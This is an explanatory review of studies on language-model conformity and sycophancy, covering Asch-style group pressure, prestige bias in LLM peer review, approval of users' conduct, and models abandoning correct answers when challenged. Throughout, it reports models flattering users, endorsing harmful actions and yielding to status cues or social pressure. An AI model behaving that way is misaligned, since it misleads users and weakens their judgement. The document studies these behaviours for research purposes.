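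Guessing probably explains some of this. The smallest models chose the correct line only 48% of the time when alone, and random guessing among three lines would give 33%. If these models either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it for about 22% of the questions (0.22 + 0.78 ÷ 3 = 0.48), and more than half of their correct answers were lucky guesses. It is sensible to give up a guess when seven others disagree. Models with at least 27 billion parameters were right 96% of the time, so guessing hardly affects their results.

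Models also conformed more on harder tasks in the rest of the set. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other eleven, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Asch also found that people conformed more when the lines were closer in length. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the average conformity rate, from 13.3% to 6.7%.

A single dissenter helped the models much less than it helped people. Soffer and colleagues replaced some of the seven wrong answers with the correct one, without asking for reasoning, and found these conformity rates:

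| Correct answers among the seven | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7–14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The rate for the large models fell with each correct answer, while the smaller models mostly kept to the wrong answer until it was close to losing its majority. A plausible reason people differ is that a person with an ally no longer has to stand alone, whereas for a model that only counts answers, one ally still leaves six answers against one.

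### Who the other participants are

Soffer and colleagues also told the models which group they and the other participants belonged to. For example, they told a Llama model that the seven participants were either Llama models like itself or GPT models. This tests the effect of peers from the same model family rather than copies of the same model. Other prompts divided the participants into AI assistants and humans, or into meaningless groups called Group Blue and Group Green. The human figures below come from a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which added group membership to Asch's design.

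| Groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Own model family / GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistants / humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Group Blue / Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| People (Abrams and colleagues) | 58% | 8% |

Telling the models that their peers came from the same family raised conformity by only three percentage points, from 13.3% with unlabelled peers, and chance could explain the rise (p = 0.09). The rise was significant without one small Llama model, which conformed less under every label, but the researchers excluded that model only after seeing the results. Telling the models that their peers were GPT models lowered conformity to 6.9%, and this drop was significant with all 12 models included.

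People conformed much more when the group was their own, with their rate rising from 32% to 58%. The models' rates also rose with their own group, but they fell by more when the wrong answer came from outsiders. The exception was human participants, whom the models followed about as often as unlabelled ones. The models may have treated unlabelled participants in a study as human.

The labels also affected conformity when one participant dissented. When six AI assistants gave the wrong answer and one human gave the right one, conformity was 20.0%, higher than when all seven were AI assistants. A model that weighs up reviewers' comments could therefore ignore a human who objects to a decision that several AI reviewers have approved. When the models reasoned first, conformity with one human dissenter was 6.9%, almost the same as with unlabelled participants and no dissenter.

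### Distributions of answers in frontier models

All 12 of those models are small or old by current standards. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent ones: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers asked a few questions a hundred times each, rather than many questions once as in most conformity experiments, so that they could compare a model's whole distribution of answers with and without a group.

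The experiment used ten sentences with a missing word. In one about the destruction of a rainforest, GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". Any word that a model wrote in at least 5% of its runs counted as one of its preferred words. The model then answered a multiple-choice question offering its favourite word and a rival. It answered first with no information about other participants' choices, and then after reading that one, two, five or ten others had all chosen whichever word it picked less often.

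When the rival word was another of the model's preferred words, one participant increased the rival's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants increased it by 49. With ten participants, the increase was 30 points for words the model had never written but that were close in meaning to its favourite, 24 points for words with a partly similar meaning, and zero for words with a different meaning. In the comparison between preferred words, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted most, by 73.

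The 49 points can't be compared with Asch's 32%, because Asch's participants heard a plainly wrong answer, while here several words fit each sentence and switching between them isn't a mistake. The nearest equivalent to a wrong answer here is a word with a different meaning, and the group had no effect in that case.

Models could produce this pattern without considering whether the group's answer is reasonable. Suppose that reading the group's answers always multiplies the odds of choosing the rival word by ten. A word with a 30% share when the model answers alone would rise to 81%, one with 1% to 9%, and one with 0.01% to 0.1%. The effect would be large when the model is undecided and tiny when it is nearly certain, which would also fit Soffer and colleagues' finding that models conform most on hard questions.

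### Fitting in and learning from others

Psychologists call it informational influence when people follow a group because they treat its answers as evidence, and normative influence when they follow it to be accepted or to avoid conflict. They usually describe Asch's result as normative because his line task was so easy that participants had little need for the group's evidence.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to separate the two by asking a question with no right answer. A meeting of 20 people had to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and said that the people it had consulted preferred the other. Bito and colleagues then changed one sentence in the prompt at a time.

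Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the public ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. The other people's opinions gave the same information about the fruit in both cases, so treating them as evidence doesn't explain the difference. To test informational influence, the researchers added that the other people had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five of the six models then conformed more. The exception, the small Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to any of these changes.

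Since a model has no career to protect, it may have changed its vote because it learned from human writing that people in such situations tend to go along with their colleagues, or because it took the mention of a performance review as a hint about how to vote. The choice was also trivial, and giving way had no downside. The experiment therefore shows that the threat of social consequences can change a model's vote, but not that it would make a model abandon a correct judgement. It also didn't give people the same test for comparison.

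### The same answer with no speaker

In a prompt modelled on Asch's experiment, several speakers give the same wrong answer. The wrong answer alone might change the model's reply. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by removing the speakers.

They gave six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions from seven collections. After the model answered, they inserted a few lines of text and asked again, with random sampling off. In the main control, the text was "The answer is B" six times, where B was the wrong option that the model itself considered most likely. Nothing indicated who was speaking. These are the shares of initially correct answers that became wrong:

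| Inserted text | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read the question carefully | 19.7% |
| An answer that was not among the options | 15.2% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named people in a conversational style | 66.8% |
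| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Adding numbered people made the wrong answer 9.1 points less persuasive, and adding named people made no real difference. Only the expert panel clearly made it more persuasive, by 12.9 points. Hu and Qu therefore call the 66.5% a floor and argue that only the increase above it should count as social influence. When they hid the answer options and let two of the models reply freely, the floor was 75.4% and the expert panel added only 2.1 points.

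Repetition does not seem to be essential either. In a test with two of the models, a single unattributed line stating a wrong answer changed 91.6% of correct answers, and six identical lines changed 74.7%. When the inserted answer was correct, the models corrected 63.1% of their earlier mistakes. This suggests that they treated the text as evidence, which would often be sensible if the text were reliable.

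Removing the speakers is an imperfect control because a chat model could read an unattributed "The answer is B" as the user's own claim and defer to the user instead of to a group. Hu and Qu tested a related possibility by adding a short description of where the text came from. The two models lost 97.0% of their correct answers with no description, 98.7% when the source was described as an expert, 91.5% when it was described as a person, and 52.0% when the prompt called the text an unrelated random string. Since nobody endorses a random string, at least some of the effect must come from the words themselves.

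The floor depends heavily on the procedure. Soffer and colleagues also tested three of Hu and Qu's six models, and none conformed more than 16.9% of the time. Hu and Qu showed the models their earlier answer and asked them to answer again, whereas Soffer and colleagues used a fresh conversation. Hu and Qu's choice of a tempting wrong answer explains little of the difference, because the models still changed 60.7% of their correct answers when shown a randomly chosen wrong answer with no speaker.

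The objection therefore applies mainly to the headline rates. Neither Soffer and colleagues nor Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested their prompts without speakers, so we can't tell how much of the 13.3%, or of the 49 points, was due to the speakers. But changing only the label from Group Blue to Group Green, with the same wrong answers, reduced conformity from 16.4% to 4.2%. The objection also doesn't apply to the difference between a public and a secret ballot. Hu and Qu had no human participants, so we don't know whether people would change their answers as often after reading an anonymous line.

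### Experts, friends and safety certificates

The expert panel's extra effect suggests that rank matters more than numbers. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested this with four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1. The prompt asked a yes/no question and reported that up to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. This answer was right half the time, whoever gave it. With nine advisers, the models gave the advisers' wrong answer at these rates:

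| Questions | Experts | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Advice from friends had about the same effect as advice from other models, with differences of at most two points. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong without advice. On the reading questions, the models made mistakes about 11% of the time without advice, so the experts misled them on roughly another 25% of questions and the other models on only about 5%. On the moral questions, the models disagreed with the reference answers in 13–38% of cases without advice, so a large part of the 38.7% may not be due to deference.

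Bajaj and Tiganj also had one person and one language model give opposite answers to the models being tested. These models seldom changed their own answers. When they did on the reading questions, they moved towards the person in 91% of cases if the person was an expert, but in only 40% if the person was a friend. Being human therefore gave an adviser no advantage, which fits the results from the experiment with AI and human participants.

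It's usually reasonable to trust nine experts who agree, and nothing in the prompt indicated that these experts were no more accurate than chance. Expertise in the subject is relevant to whether an answer is right, so it isn't purely a status cue. The study had no human participants, and people also give more weight to advice from experts, so they might have followed these experts just as often.

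Soffer and colleagues also tested a less relevant credential, describing the seven participants as "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned", which doesn't indicate how well they know science. When the model was told nothing about its own status, conformity was 19.6% when the participants had the credential and 6.2% when they lacked it. In Bito and colleagues' fruit vote, three of the six models were more likely to follow a speaker who wore the same colour shirt as someone whose earlier proposals the group had supported.

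Naming a text's source can also change how a model rates it, an effect that Germani and Spitale (2025) call source framing in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in large language models*. Academic peer review allows the best comparison with people, because researchers have tested human reviewers in the same way.

### Famous authors and human reviewers

Peer reviewers read a manuscript and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. In single-blind review they know who wrote it, and in double-blind review they don't. Huber, Inoua and colleagues' *Nobel and novice* (2022) is perhaps the clearest experiment on how an author's fame affects reviewers. A finance journal sent reviewers a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Both men also co-wrote the study. Reviewers agreed to review the paper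 without knowing who had written it, and then received a version that named only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody.

With about 100 reviewers in each group, 22.6% recommended rejection when they saw the name of Smith, who is famous, 48.2% when they saw no name, and 65.4% when they saw the name of Inoua, who is little known. The 43-point gap between the two names is too large to be chance, but it comes from one paper and two authors who differ extremely in fame.

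*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested more ordinary differences in status, using 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Four reviewers were assigned to each paper, and only two of them saw the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review (the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one) by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. For example, if a paper from a top university had a 40% chance of a positive review from a reviewer who couldn't see the names, it would have a 51% chance with one who could.

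The reviewers could bid for papers, and those who saw the authors' names bid more often for papers from top institutions. Some of the difference may therefore come from who reviewed each paper. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites a published critique of the experiment's design.

Other human studies found smaller or less regular effects. Tomkins and colleagues describe a trial with 1,498 economics papers in which showing reviewers the authors' names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, while those in the middle did better. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports the weak evidence described in its title and also cites an experiment in which 899 public health professors rated four abstracts. The professors were more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague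 when its authors seemed to come from a rich country, but the results for the other three were inconclusive.

### Prestige in reviews by language models

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted this kind of experiment for GPT-4o-mini in *Prestige over merit*. They replaced the real authors of ten papers from a leading scientific journal with invented people at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. The model acted as editor and as reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses.

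Papers from the less prestigious universities scored about 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7% of papers from the more prestigious universities. The difference in the editor's scores is well established, but the difference in rejections only just reached statistical significance. Showing any author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous papers, a larger effect than the choice of university. In the Nobel experiment, by contrast, naming the unknown author made rejection more likely.

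*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that author prestige affected neither the scores from two other models nor how often they detected errors. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.44 to papers with high-prestige authors and 7.38 to those with low-prestige authors, and Pixtral-Large gave 7.13 and 7.08. These gaps are 0.8% and 0.7% of the scores, about the same size as GPT-4o-mini's. The studies disagree about statistical significance, but their results are compatible with the same small penalty for low-prestige authors, which is easier to detect with several hundred thousand responses.

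Converting the rejection figures to odds allows a rough comparison with people:

| Study | Reviewers | Comparison | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | People | Rejection, unknown author instead of Nobel laureate | 6.5 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | People | Positive review, top university shown instead of hidden | 1.58 |
| Howell and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Rejection, low-prestige university instead of high-prestige | 1.08 |

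On these figures, the model's prestige effect is much smaller than people's, but the human figures come from other experiments. The Nobel experiment measured the effect of personal fame, and the conference experiment measured the effect of showing a name at all. GPT-4o-mini also reviewed papers that a selective journal had already published, so few were close to rejection. A small penalty could change more decisions among weaker papers. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the model's bias is smaller than, equal to or larger than people's, because no people reviewed the same manuscripts.

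Some audits of models have found larger effects. Howell and colleagues cite two. In one, which used more than 1,000 economics papers, models gave higher ratings to prominent male authors and elite institutions. The other found a strong preference for highly ranked institutions across nine models reviewing machine-learning papers. In this second audit, some biases that were barely visible in the final ratings appeared in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating. A model may therefore give two papers the same score but assign more probability to higher ratings for the more prestigious one.

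Models don't always favour higher-status people when deciding whom to help. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one person. Most of the models favoured PhD candidates over tenured professors. The three large commercial models also tended to favour people from poorer countries, while the two small open models favoured people from the Global North. The models were judging who deserved access, not the quality of anyone's work. In a pilot study where they didn't have to choose between people, every model approved every request.

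Removing authors' names may not prevent prestige bias, because a model can sometimes identify the authors from the text alone. In Howell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who had written six of the ten papers, and the researchers had to change the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising them. The model had probably seen earlier versions of those papers in training. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) avoided this possibility by using papers published after the models' training. Given only a title, an abstract and five experts who might have written the paper, the models narrowed down the likely authors more efficiently than people did, even without clues from writing style or references.

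## Experiments on agreement with the user

Most conversations with a chatbot involve no group, only a user who may already have an opinion. Studies of sycophancy measure three main kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Typical test | What counts as giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a false claim | The user adds "I believe the answer is B" to a question | The model answers B, though it answers correctly without the remark |
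| Dropping a right answer | The model answers correctly and the user asks "Are you sure?" | The model switches to a wrong answer |
| Affirming the user's conduct | The user describes a quarrel or a plan | The model approves where other people would not |

Researchers can score a model's answers to factual questions without a human panel, because those questions have correct answers. But to judge whether a model approves of users' conduct too often, they need to know what people would have said about the same conduct.

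A good result on one measure of sycophancy doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) examined the internals of two small open models and found no consistent evidence that deference to false claims, excessive praise for a user's work and approval of a user's conduct share a mechanism.

Agreement that looks the same may have different causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had a small model play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, but the model's internal states differed clearly. When the model had no assigned character and only the situation put pressure on it to agree, a simple classifier could still identify the kind of agreement from the internal states 96.7% of the time.

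Agreement is often harmless or correct. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose calling a reply sycophantic only if the user has revealed a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for example by leaving out a needed correction. A reply that comforts a grieving user, or changes an earlier answer because the user supplied new evidence, is not sycophantic under this definition.

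### Approval of the user's conduct

The largest comparison with people is Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), which appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum for judging users' behaviour. In all of them, the forum's verdict was that the poster was in the wrong.
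- 6,560 sentences in which people describe harmful or dishonest actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document.

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheng and colleagues tested them between March and August 2025, so none is current.

For the Reddit posts, the models could reply only with a verdict for or against the poster. For the other prompts, GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that explicitly affirmed the user's action, those that explicitly did not, those that affirmed it only by implication, and neutral ones. Only explicit replies count towards the main measure:

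action endorsement rate = affirming replies ÷ (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

On the advice questions, the endorsement rate was 39% for people and averaged 87% for the models. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the problematic actions.

The paper's headline claim is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is most likely the rounded average of the three results, 48.3, 51 and 47.4. It would then be in percentage points, as the 48.3 certainly is. A relative increase of 49% over the human rate of 39% would give only 58%, not the 87% that the models reached. The Decoder, a technology news site, also gives the gaps on the advice questions in percentage points, from 38 for Mistral-7B to 55 for one of the Llama models.

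Such an average would combine three results, but only the 48-point difference on the advice questions is an independent comparison with people. No people responded to the problematic actions, and the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts whose writers the forum had blamed.

That gap depends on leaving out neutral and implicit replies, which were the majority. The preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the counts, from which one can calculate shares of all replies to the advice questions:

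| Reply | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirms the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly does not affirm it | 19% | 3% |
| Implicit or neutral | 68% | 72% |

Measured this way, the gap in explicit approval is 13 points instead of 48, and two of the smaller models approved about as often as people did. The larger difference is in disapproval, which people expressed about six times as often as the models did. Cheng and colleagues had a good reason to set aside the middle categories, because two trained annotators agreed fairly well on whether a reply affirmed an action (kappa 0.67) but much less well when using all four categories (0.31). However, the 87% figure is based on just over a quarter of the models' replies.

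The results for the problematic actions have the same limitation. Endorsement rates ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on only 8% of its replies.

### A human baseline of zero

Selecting posts by their verdict can make an unbiased judge look biased towards posters. Suppose a judge disagrees with the forum on 20% of posts, equally often in each direction. On 2,000 posts where the forum blamed the poster, this judge would side with the poster 400 times, scoring 20 points above "humans". The test includes no posts where the forum sided with the poster, so the judge can never be harsher than the forum. Tossing a coin would give a score of 50%, almost exactly the models' average.

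The models were probably not guessing, since they rarely objected to anything in the advice questions either. But to separate leniency from disagreement, researchers would also need to include posts whose authors the forum had cleared and count errors in both directions. They could also ask new people to judge the same posts. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion holds with other baselines, including judgements by paid online workers. It also holds when the models can reply freely, with an endorsement rate of 56%.

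The test also doesn't show that the models were responding to the user. Li and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic only if it moves towards the user's view. A model that would clear the same person if a neighbour told the story is lenient to everyone, not just the user. To detect sycophancy, researchers could have the other party to the quarrel tell the story and see whether the verdict changes.

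### Are Reddit commenters a fair comparison?

Nearly all of the human advice came from Reddit. Professional columnists answered only 39 of the 3,027 questions, and for most of the others the human answer was the comment with the most votes. Commenters are anonymous, have no relationship with the person to protect, and write partly for an audience that rewards harsh verdicts. One told a person who had grown close to a younger colleague, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded," wording that few friends or therapists would use.

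A friend who hears one side of a quarrel may well take that side, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend could be much smaller than 48 points, but the study didn't measure it. One advantage of comparing chatbots with strangers is that strangers have no reason to flatter. If people turn to a chatbot for an outside opinion, as many say they do, a stranger's view is close to what they are asking for. The result supports the claim that these models were more approving than popular Reddit commenters, but it doesn't show that they were more approving than the people users would otherwise have asked.

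### How approval affects the user

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how an approving reply affects the person who reads it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, in the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that cleared or blamed them. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply's style was warm or neutral, and the other varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI.

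In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. All participants gave ratings on seven-point scales. These are the differences between people who received approval and people who received disapproval:

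| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | +2.04 points (+62%) | −1.45 points (−28%) |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | +1.53 points (+43%) | −1.03 points (−21%) |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 points (+25%) | −0.49 points (−10%) |

The changes in points are more informative than the percentages, which depend on the scale starting at 1. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same 2.04-point rise would have been about 90%. The effect was smallest in the most realistic setting, where people discussed their own conflicts.

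None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so the 1.04-point difference could have arisen because the approving chatbot made people surer of themselves, because the disapproving one made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The experiments mostly measured intentions, but the researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. In these letters, 75% of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

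Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the style and live-chat experiments, they also trusted the approving AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also had trouble recognising flattery. According to Stanford University (2026), participants rated the approving and disapproving AIs as equally objective, perhaps because the approving one seldom told users outright that they were right. For example, when a user asked about deceiving their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

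People trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but its supposed source made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement. Flattery from a human adviser would therefore probably do similar damage. The concern about chatbots is that they may flatter more often and reach many more people.

Approval can also mislead someone who is trying to work out a fact. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting with the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed another set that was meant to fit the rule. If someone guesses that the numbers go up by two, seeing 8-10-12 will seem to confirm the guess, whereas 2-8-14 would show that it is wrong.

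When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with GPT-5.1's default behaviour, about the same as the 8.4% who did when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm every guess. Participants with the default chatbot also became more confident.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational user. Suppose 70 of 100 users believe the numbers go up by two and 30 believe the numbers are all even. If the chatbot builds every example from the user's guess, the examples contain no information about the true rule, and on average the split stays at 70 to 30. But each user who mistakes the examples for independent evidence becomes more confident in their guess.

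When GPT-5.1 gave an example that fit a guess, it may have been continuing the pattern it was given rather than flattering the user. People who played the original version of this game in the 1960s also chose examples that confirmed their own guesses. The GPT-5.1 experiment had no human partners, so it doesn't show whether a person would have picked more useful examples.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

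Users can signal the answer they want without arguing for it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested tag questions, the short endings that invite agreement. He began with 45 models in July 2026 and had tested 106 by October. The prompts covered 20 decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take, and the models could reply only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options for each decision so that a model's own preference between them would cancel out.

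Averaged over the models, these are the shares of "yes" answers:

| Form of the question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The leading question "Luna is the better choice, right?" reduced agreement on average, but the effect differed between generations of models. Compared with the neutral question in the table's top row, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agreed 4 and 7 points more often, while the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 28 and 39 points less often. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, 48 of the 49 models with a clear negative effect still showed it, so the preference for the word "no" found in other experiments doesn't fully explain the effect.

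However, newer models are not generally resistant to users' wishes. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after this statement, though both wordings show the same preference. Parikh concludes that the models react to the form of the sentence. He suggests that training against requests of this kind may be the reason, but his data can't confirm it.

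It is less clear whether the extra 24 points are a fault. If someone has settled on a name for their own cat, that is a good reason to think it is the better name for them, though the same is only partly true of a job offer. The word "maybe" also changes the question, because it is reasonable to agree that either of two names might be better. Parikh's third form of the question limits that reading, but the models still agreed 21 points more often with "maybe?" than with "right?".

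The choice of neutral question affects the result as much as the cue does. Across the panel, the average effect of "right?" was −7 points when the neutral question used the first wording in the table, −1 when it listed both names, and −17 when it was "Should I go with Luna?". By choosing a different neutral question, a company could make the same model look unaffected by leading questions or strongly inclined to answer against them. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a friend would also agree more readily with someone who sounds unsure.

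### Right answers under challenge

Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues in which models gave way to users' objections in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. A single "flip rate" that combines harmful and helpful changes can therefore make a model look much worse than it is.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) separates the two directions. When a user challenged a correct answer, a small Qwen model changed to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and a small Llama model 43.1%. When the same kind of challenge followed a wrong answer, they moved to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. If a user challenges every answer, and a share *a* of the answers was right to begin with, the change in accuracy is roughly

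0.13 × (1 − a) − 0.42 × a

This is negative whenever the model was right on more than about 24% of the questions, so doubting answers indiscriminately would do more harm than good for almost any useful model with these rates.

More capable models also change their answers, but they differ in what makes them do so. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on 11 frontier models. In some tests the user asserted the opposite answer, and in others the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer. As a control, they repeated every conversation without the user's objection. The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. A model that holds steady when asked "Are you sure?" could therefore yield easily when a user states a wrong answer.

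Huang and Zhang also found that objections had several times more effect when a model was close to undecided, as in the experiments on group pressure. But in the models that changed most, about half of the total effect came from questions on which they were certain. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any reasoning.

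How often models give in to a challenge also depends on the subject. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible arguments for wrong ones. Models abandoned the correct answer more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics, where a model can check an argument step by step. Much of the work organisations want LLM judges to do is closer to law than to mathematics.

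These experiments compare models with one another. People also abandon correct answers when someone questions them, and without a matched group of students or doctors, we can't tell from the models' rates whether models do so more often than people.

### When agreeing is rational

A user's opinion is evidence, and a judge who ignored it would be making a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the right amount of movement if one knows how reliable the user is:

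new odds = old odds × (chance that the user says this if it is true ÷ chance that the user says it if it is false)

Suppose a question has two answers, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, and the user says "I think it's B." Suppose also that the user is right 60% of the time on such questions, and that the user's errors are independent of the model's. The model's initial odds for B are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. The user's remark multiplies these odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, which raises them to 0.64, a probability of 39%.

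The model should therefore lower its probability for A but still answer A. If its probability for B rises to 80%, it has risen 41 points too far, and that excess is sycophantic. If the user were right 80% of the time, the probability for B should rise to 63%, and the model should switch to B. With two options, the model should switch when the user's reliability is greater than its confidence in its original answer. A test that counts every switch as a failure penalises a model for switching even when the user's answer is more likely to be correct.

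Even "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong, because people tend to question answers that look wrong. Suppose users doubt 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. A model that was 80% confident in its answer should then drop to 40% when questioned, because the probability that an answer is right and doubted is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the probability that it is wrong and doubted is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and 0.08 is 40% of their sum. In an experiment that challenges every answer, the question carries no information and the model should stay at 80%, but it cannot detect that it is in such an experiment.

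This argument is a better defence of losing confidence than of the two small models' results. If users doubted answers as selectively as in this example, 40% of the doubted answers would still be right. At the reported rates, those models break even when 24% are right, so they would lose more right answers than they gained.

### Separating excess from reasonable updating

*BASIL* (2025), by Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, compares a model's probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule, both in a neutral version of a problem and in a version with social pressure from the user. If the correct probability is 39%, as in the example above, a model that moves from 50% in the neutral version to 60% under pressure becomes less accurate, while one that moves from 30% to 36% becomes more accurate. *BASIL* reports that pressure increased the errors of models that already updated too much, and almost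 always reduced the errors of those that updated too little. The latter models are still sycophantic, since the user's wishes are not evidence, but a measure of accuracy alone would count their sycophancy as an improvement.

In most conversations nobody knows how reliable the user is, so the correct probability to assign to the user's claim is unknown. Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the claim the same and changing its source. They gave multiple-choice questions to two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), and added a sentence saying that a tempting wrong answer was correct. They attributed this claim to the user, a friend or other person without credentials, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

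The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). A tendency to please the user cannot alone explain these results. But the models followed the user more often than they followed another person without credentials who made the same unsupported claim. That difference is a better estimate of favouritism towards the user than the total rate at which the models followed the user, though a user who has thought about the question may deserve slightly more weight than an unnamed friend.

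Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the models were saying what the user wanted to hear without accepting it. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and said in both cases that the score depended on accuracy. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way. Separate questions confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers. In the fruit vote from the conformity experiments, by contrast, several models followed the group more often in a public ballot than in a secret one. A model could still have learned in training to favour users' claims even when no user will see the answer.

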